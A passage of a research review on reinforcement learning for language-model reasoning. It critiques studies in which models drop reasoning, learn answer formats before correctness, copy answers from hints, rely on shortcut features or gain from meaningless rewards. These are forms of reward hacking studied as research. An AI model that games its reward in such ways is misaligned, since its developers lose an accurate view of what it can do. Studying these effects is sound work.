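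$$(a_1-a_0)\,\Delta_c>(f_1-f_0)\,\Delta_f$$

On hard maths problems the left side is large, because direct answers are usually wrong. It is close to zero when guessing works as well as reasoning, as in the subjective labelling task where the trace shrank towards zero. Classifying memes may be a similar case. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), completions on one dataset kept getting shorter unless the reward included a term for thinking length.

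The inequality does not account for sampling. GRPO compares only the completions the model writes, so a better way of answering has no effect on training if it never appears in a group.

### A reward that accepts bare answers

*Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compares two format rewards, one of which makes thinking optional. The strict reward accepts only a block of reasoning in thinking tags, followed by an answer block with a boxed result. The permissive reward also accepts several alternating thinking and answer blocks, or an answer block with no thinking. It gives +3 for an accepted format and −4 for anything else. A separate correctness reward gives +3 for a right answer and −5 for a wrong or unreadable one.

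The researchers trained six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Yi families, on maths, programming and logic. They used GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++, a related method that compares each reward with the whole batch instead of the group. Their settings specify the Dr. GRPO loss for both GRPO and DAPO, so dividing by length probably doesn't explain the results, although the formula they print for Dr. GRPO still contains the division.

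Every model that Sanyal and colleagues trained with the permissive reward ended up writing only an answer block, though they had expected the models to think at length on hard problems and skip the thinking on easy ones. They call this outcome the "Cognitive Shortcut" and conclude that training favors the easiest way to earn the reward.

The table gives the average accuracy of the six models on each task, in per cent.

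| Task | Strict reward | Permissive reward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| rStar-Coder (programming) | 68.6 | 65.8 |
| ReClor (logical reading comprehension) | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| Planning-Mystery (planning puzzles) | 73.3 | 70.3 |

The strict reward did better in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all smaller than one point. Its average advantage across all 24 was 3.6 points. These results are not very mixed, although Sanyal and colleagues describe them that way in their table's caption.

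It is less clear why the models gave up that accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues argue that training is biased towards simple formats and doesn't just maximise the expected reward. But the bare answer may have had an equal or higher expected reward because its format broke less often. A correct answer gets 8 more reward than a wrong one, so 3.6 points of accuracy add about 0.29 per completion. A valid format gets 7 more than a broken one, so the average rewards would be equal if the think-then-answer format broke only about four percentage points more often than the bare answer. A difference of that size is plausible, at least early in training, because longer outputs with more tags have more ways to go wrong. The study doesn't report how often each format failed.

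The prompts also differed: the strict-reward prompt told the model that it had to think first, while the permissive-reward prompt said it could think if it did not feel comfortable answering. Sanyal and colleagues consider the permissive wording neutral, but it presents thinking as a fallback for an unsure model, so some of the accuracy gap may come from the prompt.

There is also little sign of repeated runs. A typical run took about 7.5 GPU-hours and the whole study about 200, which is enough for about 27 runs, but the accuracy table alone has 48 entries. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall 21-to-3 split, but any single comparison could be noise.

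### Reasoning inside the answer block

An output with only an answer block can still contain reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues show a Qwen model's answers to three maths problems after each kind of training. In two of them, the permissively trained model reasons inside the answer block, for instance by defining a ship's speed as a variable and deriving a result. In the third, it writes only 10, but the correct answer is 13.

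So the model kept a reasoning trace in two of these three cases and dropped only the thinking tags. The reasoning may still have become shorter or worse. The permissively trained model got all three problems wrong, while the strictly trained model got them all right. But we can't estimate from three hand-picked examples how often the reasoning disappeared and how often it just moved outside the tags.

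The permissive reward also gives full format credit to a response containing only an answer block. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a reward explicitly gives credit for bare answers, but it does not show what a reward for correctness alone would do.

### Which format comes first

To measure how strong the preference is, Sanyal and colleagues defined three formats:

- The boxed format needs only a boxed answer somewhere in the text.
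- The answer-tag format needs the boxed answer to be inside answer tags.
- The full format needs a thinking block followed directly by an answer block with a boxed answer.

Each format includes the requirements of the simpler ones, and in the first test all three rewards were equal. A completion in the full format therefore received three rewards, and a plain boxed answer received one. The reward for the boxed format rose first and levelled off within 200 to 300 steps. The answer-tag reward rose next, and the full-format reward rose last.

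The definitions guarantee part of this order. Every completion in the full format also counts as boxed, so the boxed format is always at least as common as the full one. The finding is the delay between the curves, because a model that went straight to the full format would have raised all three curves together.

Sanyal and colleagues contradict themselves about how this test ended. They write in the introduction that the models never learned the full format, but in the results they write that the full-format reward rose once the answer-tag reward was well on its way to converging. Only the second account matches their description of the curves.

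Sampling could explain the delay without any preference for simplicity. The GRPO runs used groups of five completions. If 1 per cent of completions use a format, only about 5 per cent of groups contain an example to reinforce. If half use it, 94 per cent of groups contain completions both with and without it. Models that have seen a lot of maths already tend to box their answers, so the boxed format starts out more common. Completions can also fail the full format over details unrelated to reasoning, such as a line break between the two blocks.

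In a second test, the researchers raised the rewards to 1, 2 and 4, so that the full format earned 7 in total. The models still learned the boxed format first. The other two made little progress for about 150 to 200 steps, then rose together. Sanyal and colleagues write in their abstract that the collapse persists even with rewards four times as large. But the models did learn the full format in this test, so it would be more accurate to say that learning was delayed.

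The last test made the formats mutually exclusive and rewarded them equally. A boxed answer now had to end the text, with no closing tag after it. Every run settled on the boxed format, even though the prompt asked for thinking and answer tags. The rewards for the other two formats stayed at their starting values.

This is the clearest evidence that training favors the format easiest to produce, but it has little to do with reasoning. The boxed format accepts any text that ends in a boxed answer, including a thousand words of careful working. The flat curves also suggest that the models almost never produced the other formats exactly as required, which would have left GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

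### Loosening the KL penalty

Sanyal and colleagues then tested whether the KL penalty keeps a model from finding the shortcut. They compared two runs with the permissive reward, using penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Both weights are high compared with the 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath. Over about 250 steps, the run with the weaker penalty moved further from the starting model, received more reward and wrote shorter completions than the other run.

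In a separate, longer run of Qwen-2.5-7B, the reward and the divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped near step 600, and the completion length dropped steeply.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a model must be free to change its behaviour before it can find the shortcut. That is probably right, but a strong KL penalty slows any large change, good or bad. The jump in divergence near step 600 can't be a separate cause, since divergence only measures how much the model's behaviour has changed.

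The comparison of the two penalties also seems to have stopped early. Even the run with the weaker penalty reached an average reward of only about −4. A model that always used a permitted format and always gave a wrong answer would average −2, so the models in both runs must still have been breaking the format often.

The researchers attribute the surge near step 600 to format rather than better answers. Their plots can't confirm this because they combine the two rewards. The accuracy table can't confirm it either, because it compares two trained models and gives no scores from before training.

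### Correctness rewards on hard maths

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary correctness rewards. Its baseline runs gave a reward of 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong but readable one and 0 for an unreadable one. The prompt opened a thinking block, but the reward didn't require the model to write anything in it.

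The models kept reasoning. On MATH, the traces of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 327 tokens before training and 321 after, and those of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct grew from 222 to 452. The same models fine-tuned to answer without a trace solved only 14 and 18 per cent of the problems, compared with 43 and 56 per cent for the models that reasoned, so dropping the trace would lose a lot of reward.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports a small effect in the same direction. The experiment applied a single GRPO step to Qwen3-8B, rewarding only correctness, and measured how far the model's internal activations shifted towards thinking. The measure rose by 0.0075, and by 0.0072 when the update used only the correct responses and 0.0057 when it used only the wrong ones. One step on one model is weak evidence about a full run, but it counts against the idea that training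 always starts by pushing a model away from reasoning.

### When the reward is the likelihood of a reference answer

The main subject of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' study is a reward for tasks such as proofs, where a program can't easily check the answer. The model reads a prompt $p$ and writes a trace $z$. The reward is the log-probability that the model then assigns to a reference answer $a^*$:

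$$R=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid p,z)$$

If a trace raises the probability of the reference answer from 1 to 10 per cent, the reward rises from −4.6 to −2.3. The model doesn't have to produce an answer of its own.

The researchers trained both 3-billion-parameter models on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR have short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof contains proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions, mostly with long answers. The table gives the average trace length in tokens, including formatting, which takes up about 5 tokens even when there is no reasoning.

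| Dataset and model | Before training | Correctness reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama | 327 | 321 | 299 |
| MATH, Qwen | 222 | 452 | 381 |
| DeepScaleR, Llama | 355 | 295 | 437 |
| DeepScaleR, Qwen | 218 | 454 | 533 |
| NuminaProof, Llama | 474 | – | 9 |
| NuminaProof, Qwen | 226 | – | 5 |
| Alpaca, Llama | 134 | – | 14 |
| Alpaca, Qwen | 84 | – | 17 |

With the log-probability reward, the length of the reasoning traces on the two maths sets dipped early in training and then recovered. The runs that rewarded correctness had no such dip. On proofs and instructions, the traces collapsed to about 10 tokens and stayed there.

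The collapse did no measurable harm. Kwiatkowski and colleagues track perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the reference answer more likely. For Llama on proofs, it fell from 3.62 to 3.04, the same as ordinary fine-tuning without a reasoning trace. Training had in effect taught the model to answer directly, and by this measure the reasoning had added nothing.

Long traces weren't necessarily useful either. When the reward was the plain probability of the reference answer, without the logarithm, Llama's traces on proofs stayed at about 470 tokens because the model learned almost nothing. At a perplexity of 3.62 per token, a 100-token reference answer has a probability of around $10^{-56}$, and differences between rewards that small are too small for the model to learn much from.

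Traces probably shortened early in training because shorter ones tended to earn more reward. Before training, the researchers sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and measured the correlation between a trace's length and the reward, which was the log-probability of the correct answer after the trace. Within a single problem, the correlation was negative on average for both MATH and NuminaProof. It was slightly positive when they pooled all the proof problems, but group-relative training compares traces only with others for the same problem, so the within-problem correlation is the one that matters. With plain probability as the reward, the within-problem correlation on MATH was slightly positive, and the traces did not shorten early on.

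The starting models also assigned the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after a trace they had generated. They had apparently not yet learned to use a trace to predict the answer.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways of preventing the collapse on the datasets with long answers:

- They strengthened the KL penalty. This kept the traces longer, but made the reference answers less likely.
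- They added a penalty for every token by which a trace fell short of a minimum, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens. This had the same drawback.
- They first fine-tuned the Llama model to predict proofs after its own traces, without training the traces themselves. In later reinforcement learning the traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5, but the results only matched fine-tuning without reasoning.

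So the researchers could keep the reasoning text but couldn't make it useful. Reasoning may still help on these tasks, though. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that in an earlier study, training with a related reward eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning on long answers, but it took about ten times as many training steps and larger batches.

They don't claim to know why the traces recover on maths but not on proofs. One suggestion is that long traces take longer to improve because it is harder to work out which of many tokens helped. But then forcing the traces to stay long should have helped later, and it didn't. Another is that a long answer gives the model enough tokens to do the reasoning internally while it writes, whereas a short maths answer doesn't. They suggest testing this on answers of intermediate length. The training settings also differed slightly, with no KL penalty in the main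 runs on proofs and instructions and a very small one in the maths runs.

### Copying the answer from a hint

Reasoning also becomes unnecessary when the prompt contains the answer. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the complete reference solution as a hint in every prompt. The training reward rose quickly because the model could copy the answer from the hint in a few tokens. The model did poorly on validation questions without hints.

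The same researchers give a starker example in a simulation with synthetic problems that require a short series of decisions. The full solution to each problem also revealed its final answer. When they removed the solution, a model trained with it always visible scored 1 per cent, the same as guessing.

Withholding hints failed in a different way. Plain GRPO reached 99.1 per cent on the easy problems but 0.0 per cent on the hard ones, because almost every group of attempts contained only failures. Phan and colleagues' own method starts without hints, reveals a little more of the solution after each failed round and hides some again after each success. It keeps a hinted answer only if that answer scores higher than every unhinted attempt, and then trains the model to produce it from the original question alone. The method reached 99.5 per cent on the hard problems.

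In the full-hint runs, the model earned a high training reward with very short completions but could not solve the problem. A model that had become very efficient would show much the same reward and completion length.

### A bound on shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, set out conditions under which rewards for final answers should favour shortcuts. They divide the information in a question into a reasoning feature $C$, a shortcut feature $S$ and noise. In a word problem, $C$ would be the required arithmetic, and $S$ might be a phrase that happens to go with a particular answer. They make two main assumptions:

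- In the training data, once $S$ is known, $C$ gives no further information about the reward $R$. In symbols, $R\perp C\mid S$.
- The shortcut is much easier to learn, meaning that a model starting from random parameters needs far fewer examples to learn $S$ than to learn $C$.

Under these assumptions, a model can earn the full training reward with an internal representation $Z$ that depends only on the shortcut. Such a representation carries no information about the reasoning beyond what the shortcut already contains:

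$$I(Z;C\mid S)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

The equation holds almost by definition, since nothing computed from $S$ alone can add information about $C$. It is harder to show that training would produce that representation. Chen and colleagues argue for this from the second assumption and the general tendency of gradient-based training to find simple solutions first, but they do not prove it. The models also start from extensive pretraining, which may already have made some reasoning easy.

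The first assumption is also hard to meet. It resembles the extreme case in Wen and colleagues' analysis, where good reasoning no longer makes a correct answer more likely. A badly constructed multiple-choice set might come close to this case, but free-form competition maths probably doesn't.

A second theorem concerns a model that already relies entirely on the shortcut. Let $\eta$ be the share of new problems on which the shortcut still works, and let $\delta$ be the least average loss on the others. The expected loss on new problems is then

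$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{new}}=\eta L_{\mathrm{works}}+(1-\eta)L_{\mathrm{fails}}\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

If the shortcut works on 70 per cent of the new problems and the average loss on the rest is at least 0.5, the expected loss can't fall below 0.15. This bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so ten times as much data of the same kind wouldn't lower it. Examples on which the shortcut fails could change what the model learns. This is a useful argument for varied data, although the theorem assumes, rather than predicts, that the model uses the shortcut.

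Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 472 MATH problems with altered rules, such as adding before multiplying, which would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. Qwen2.5-7B trained on final answers scored 79.2 per cent on the original problems and 43.6 per cent on the altered ones. The same model rewarded for correct steps scored 81.1 and 73.4 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B, also trained on final answers, scored 30 and 24 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

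The differences are large, but the study reports no scores from before training. The models learned the usual order of operations in pretraining, so they may already have done poorly with the altered rules. The results are good evidence that rewarding final answers didn't remove the habit of applying the usual order, but weaker evidence that it created such a habit.

The models also kept writing out their reasoning. Those trained on final answers often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated by the old one, so a model can take a shortcut and still produce a full trace.

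### A proof that needs simple examples

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion for a task with no such shortcut. The input lists the links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, in arbitrary order, along with a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain containing the starting point. It may write down other points along the way, and it receives a reward of 1 if it finishes at the correct end and 0 otherwise.

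If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every version of this task in one step, but a model that moves from point to point can solve it easily. A model that moves back and forth along the correct chain also eventually solves it, and the reward doesn't penalise the extra steps.

The proof covers a much simplified model:

- It has a single layer with linear attention, and only its attention weights are trained.
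- It starts with a slight preference for moving forward along a chain over moving backward, and with some chance of switching chains.
- It treats all points alike at the start.
- Training follows the exact average gradient in continuous time, without the noise of sampling.

Suppose a fixed share $c$ of the training examples start within a fixed number of steps of the end, and the rest start far away. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that each step then goes forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after a training time of order

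$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This holds for every starting point, including ones further from the end than any in training. Training therefore leads to the direct route even though a wasteful one would also earn the reward.

If every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, and the chain is long, the model learns almost nothing in any practical amount of training time. Its outputs stay within $\varepsilon$ of their original distribution until a time of order $\varepsilon^2e^{\kappa n}$, for some positive constant $\kappa$.

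The reason is that errors wipe out the signal. Call a step a long jump if it changes the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump and $q$ is the success rate without any, the chance of a correct answer is

$$(1-h)\,q+\tfrac12h$$

Suppose each step has a 10 per cent chance of being a long jump and otherwise goes forward. The model succeeds 79.5 per cent of the time from 5 steps away, but only 50.3 per cent of the time from 50 steps away, barely better than a coin toss. Reducing the chance of a long jump to 9 per cent raises success to 81.2 per cent from 5 steps away, but only to 50.4 per cent from 50. Because better reasoning hardly changes the reward on long chains, training on them alone can't teach it, and the model also needs simple examples, where the improvement has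 a visible effect on the reward.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tried a related task on real language models, using systems of equations in which each variable may depend on several others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a reward for the final answer and the output format, then tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on problems that hard gave 52.9 per cent accuracy. An even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2 per cent, and a mixture of 1 to 10 gave 91.6 per cent, even though it included no problems as hard as the test.

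The paper describes training on hard problems alone as a complete failure to generalise, which is a strong term for a result of 52.9 per cent, but the benefit of the mixture is still very large. In a further test on single chains of equations, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions first traced the chain back and then calculated forward along it, so the correct answers seem to come from the intended method.

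The simple problems have to lead somewhere, though. Training on very simple problems alone also failed on the hard ones.

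## Learning the answer format instead of the task

A checker can reward a correct answer only if it can find that answer in the model's output. Training on final answers therefore teaches a model how to format its answer as well as how to reach it, and the format is usually easier to learn. In tests by Sanyal and colleagues, for instance, models learned the simplest rewarded format first.

There is good evidence that format learning explains much of the early improvement in many training runs and can greatly inflate measured gains. The evidence that it harms performance on other tasks is weaker. It can stop a model from using a different format on request, but few experiments show that it makes the model worse at solving problems.

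### How format enters the reward

Some developers reward format directly, as DeepSeek did with its tags. Format can also affect the score through the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends with a sentence saying the answer is B, and a version trained by reinforcement learning ends with B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong.

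Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, split such a score into two factors:

$$\text{score}=q\,u$$

A model's score is $qu$, where $q$ is the share of completions in which the extractor finds an answer and $u$ is the share of those answers that are correct. If $q$ is 0.2 and $u$ is 0.7, the model scores 14 per cent. If the answers the extractor missed were just as accurate, learning to use the right format every time would raise the score to 70 per cent without any improvement in maths.

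### Why format comes first

Consider a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required form and 0 for anything else. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and uses the required form with probability $f$, independently of each other. The average reward is then $pf$. Completions in the right form earn $p$ on average and correct completions earn $f$, so their average advantages, before dividing by the standard deviation, are

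$$A_{\text{format}}=p(1-f),\qquad A_{\text{correct}}=f(1-p)$$

Format has the larger advantage exactly when the model finds the right answer more often than it presents an answer in the required form ($p>f$). With $p=0.6$ and $f=0.3$, the advantage is 0.42 for format and 0.12 for correctness. If $p$ stays at 0.6, the two are equal at $f=0.6$, and at $f=0.95$ the advantage is 0.03 for format and 0.38 for correctness. Training therefore mostly reinforces format until $f$ reaches $p$, and then mostly reinforces correctness.

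Repetition also helps the model learn the format. Every question requires the same few formatting tokens, so the updates from different questions add up. The reasoning varies between questions, so an update that helps with one may do little for the next.

A separate format reward gives an even steadier signal. If 44 per cent of completions use the format, about 99 per cent of groups of eight contain some that use it and some that don't. On a question that the model solves 2 per cent of the time, only 15 per cent of groups contain a correct answer.

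The format reward provides less training signal as more outputs follow the format. In the forum post *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a practitioner training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct describes a format reward that rose quickly and then stayed at about 0.96. The practitioner suspects that the advantages vanish as the reward nears its maximum, while the KL penalty keeps pulling the model back towards its original behaviour. This explanation is plausible but untested. The run used groups of four, so about 15 per cent of groups would still contain a formatting failure at that level, and the signal would be weak but not absent.

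Dividing each completion's loss by its length changes how likely the model is to use a format, regardless of whether the format helped. If every completion in a group opens with the same tag, the advantages sum to zero and their effects on the tag should cancel. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that they don't cancel when the loss weights completions by length. With two correct answers of 100 tokens and two wrong ones of 400, the tag's updates are weighted +0.01 twice and −0.0025 twice, so its probability rises even though right and wrong answers used it equally.

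### A format-only reward on GSM8K

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct shows what can happen when the reward covers format alone. The model trained with GRPO on 100 GSM8K questions, with eight completions per question and a limit of 512 tokens. The prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final answer in tags. One run rewarded only the tags, a second rewarded a correct number anywhere in the text, and a third combined the two, weighting format at 0.3 and accuracy at 0.7. The table shows each measure before and after training, with the last number in a completion treated as its answer.

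| Reward | Use of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Combined | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format-only reward, most of the drop in accuracy came early. By step 20, the model used the tags in 97 per cent of completions and its accuracy had fallen to 0.060. Right and wrong answers in tags earned the same reward, so training did nothing to preserve accuracy. Accuracy did not collapse with the combined reward.

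The experiment also shows that the choice of extractor and decoding method can change the conclusion about a run. Three more models were trained with different extractors in the reward. One test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and had another language model judge the answers to 50 questions. The other test sampled completions, as training does, and took the last number in each as the answer.

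| Extractor used in the reward | Judge, greedy decoding | Last number, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Number in the answer tags | 0.480 | 0.282 |

All three runs improved the model on the sampled measure, but none clearly improved it on the greedy measure, where the run rewarded on the last number answered seven fewer of the 50 questions correctly. Yet the last-number extractor was the most reliable of the three when the judge checked them on 500 completions. It credited 91 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 31 per cent for the tag extractor, and it credited far fewer wrong answers than the extractor that accepts a correct number anywhere.

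In the run rewarded on tagged answers, the training metric rose from 0.100 to 0.270. Over the same period, use of the tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, so accuracy among tagged answers rose only from 24 to 30 per cent. About two thirds of the apparent gain came from using the tags more often.

All of these runs used one random seed, so the ranking of the extractors may not hold with others. The collapse under the format-only reward is too large and steady to be noise in the evaluation, but the result might differ with another seed or a larger model. In a trial of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewarding a correct number anywhere raised the use of tags from 0.230 to 0.398 instead of nearly eliminating it.

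### Weighting format against accuracy

A reward that gives format and accuracy equal weight may still favour whichever is easier. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a mix of reasoning problems and perception tasks. The format reward levelled off within about 50 steps, while accuracy kept fluctuating. They compared equal weights with a method that gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or unstable. The format reward rose faster with equal weights at first, but from around step 40 it was higher with the adjusted weights. Accuracy was also higher with the adjusted weights, by a growing margin. On MathVerse, a test of visual maths, the final scores were 36.1 per cent with equal weights and 40.8 per cent with adjusted ones.

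The adjustment gives each objective a weight proportional to $e^{s/5}$, where $s$ is the sum of a measure of recent progress and a measure of instability. Late in training, $s$ was about 1.0 for format and 1.3 for accuracy, so accuracy got only about 6 per cent more weight. Such a small change probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

In a separate test, Phan, Yang and colleagues applied the same thinking reward to every task, including segmentation, where the model marks out an object in an image. Even with this reward, the thinking on segmentation shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen, and often to almost nothing. They conclude that segmentation doesn't need written reasoning, and in later runs they rewarded thinking only on tasks that benefit from it. On reasoning problems, their full method cut the thinking from about 67 words to 27 while preserving accuracy.

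### How much of the early gain is format

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for correct answers with a format-only reward, which required the answer to parse as valid maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved equally with either reward for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for roughly 85 per cent of the total improvement. The format-only run then levelled off.

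The researchers repeated the comparison on other models. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three maths benchmarks and the share of the correctness reward's gain that the format reward achieved.

| Starting model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
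| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

The format reward worked best on models that already had the necessary skill. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got the right answer to 94 per cent of the MATH500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and training with any of the rewards barely changed that figure. This may be why the format reward helped here but ruined accuracy in the GSM8K experiment, though the two experiments also differ in model size, format and data.

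Completions got shorter in the first 30 steps with every reward. Xin and colleagues then tried to reverse the decline by adding a length reward to the format reward. For a completion that uses a fraction $x$ of the maximum length, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-(1-2x)^2 & x\le 0.5\\ 1-2(2x-1)^2 & x>0.5\end{cases}$$

The length reward peaks at half the length limit and falls to −1 at the limit. With this reward, completions grew by 14 per cent between steps 30 and 100, and the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 56.8 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for the correctness reward. Over half of that lead comes from two extra problems out of 30 on AIME. A reward that simply rose with length did badly, and by step 54 more than half of the completions ran into the limit.

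Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar order of events inside a model. They examined 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into components people can often interpret. Training strengthened components linked to arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and breaks between steps, and weakened those linked to the objects and units in the problem. About 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

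The model learned the answer format early and got better at answering later. Adding the strengthened components to the untrained model's activity raised its accuracy from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent when answers had to be in the trained format. Training itself had raised it to 17.5 per cent. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, but it rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent when Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps.

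A format can also be a way of solving the problem. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on solutions in several styles, some in code and some in plain language, then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K that rewarded only correct answers. Within the first pass through the data, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost everything in one style, a simple kind of code, and its accuracy rose fastest during that switch. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to settle on plain language.

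The style that became dominant was usually, but not always, the most accurate one. In one mixture, the simple code became dominant even though it made up only 28 per cent of the starting output, against 62 per cent for another style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of that other style in pretraining, it became dominant instead, although it was less accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety with little loss of accuracy.

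### Gains from meaningless rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
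| Chance (a coin toss for each completion) | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

Format alone can't explain these results, because the random reward did better than the format reward. Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers used code, and these were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training raised the share with code to about 90 per cent or more. Even if every answer had used code, overall accuracy would have risen only 11.5 points, to 60.9 per cent, unless the code answers also became more accurate. Without such an improvement, the switch to code explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

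The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the meaningless rewards. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the Qwen results:

- Clipping amplifies habits from pretraining even when the reward carries no information. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* favours this account.
- The model had seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.
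- Stronger models can benefit from random rewards whatever their family, and the clipping effect is too small to matter.

Researchers also disagree about whether random rewards improve reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that one group found they don't do so reliably and can make it worse.

Adapting to the format probably accounts for part of the gains from reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that training largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the accuracy it already had without the chat template, the standard text wrapped around a prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that accuracy on LiveMathBench, a newer test, improved only slightly, and that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the model had adapted to the format.

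### How much of a measured gain is format

If the starting model scores low because of its answer format, training appears to achieve more than it does. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven popular papers with official or standardised results. Most of the papers understated the starting model's score, and in several the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly evaluated. Poor format handling was one cause, along with sampling temperature and length limits. Some official scores came from prompts with worked examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with a better prompt.

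Lyu measured the effect of format by scoring the same outputs twice, once with extractors from public code and once with an extractor that also reads answers stated in the text. The format gain is the part of the gain that disappears with the second extractor. For four pairs of base and trained models with 7 billion parameters, including three of Zeng and colleagues' models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside maths was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the other extractor. Pooled across the comparisons, format gain made up 82 per cent of the reported gain, or 77 per cent when language models read the answers instead.

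The result depends on the extractor. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, the measured gain from the same outputs was 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers, 1.0 when it also accepted answer letters in the text, and −1.8 when it looked for a line starting with "Answer:". The result also depends on the models. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, the format share was only about 2 per cent, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. Zeng and colleagues' evaluation was based on code that reads letters in the text, so the 82 per cent isn't an estimate for their published results.

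The effect can be just as large on the training task. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and required the answer to follow four hash signs. The model's strict score, which counts only answers in that format, rose from 11.1 to 75.4 per cent, but its score with an extractor that accepted other formats rose by only 4.6 points. Without any of this training, one worked example in the prompt raised the strict score to 55.5 per cent. When they rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash signs, the average gain in the strict score over three seeds fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

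People also read a sample of the answers. Their best estimate of the real gain was between 2 and 5 points, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out no gain. Even so, the strict score clearly overstated the improvement.

### Asking for a different format

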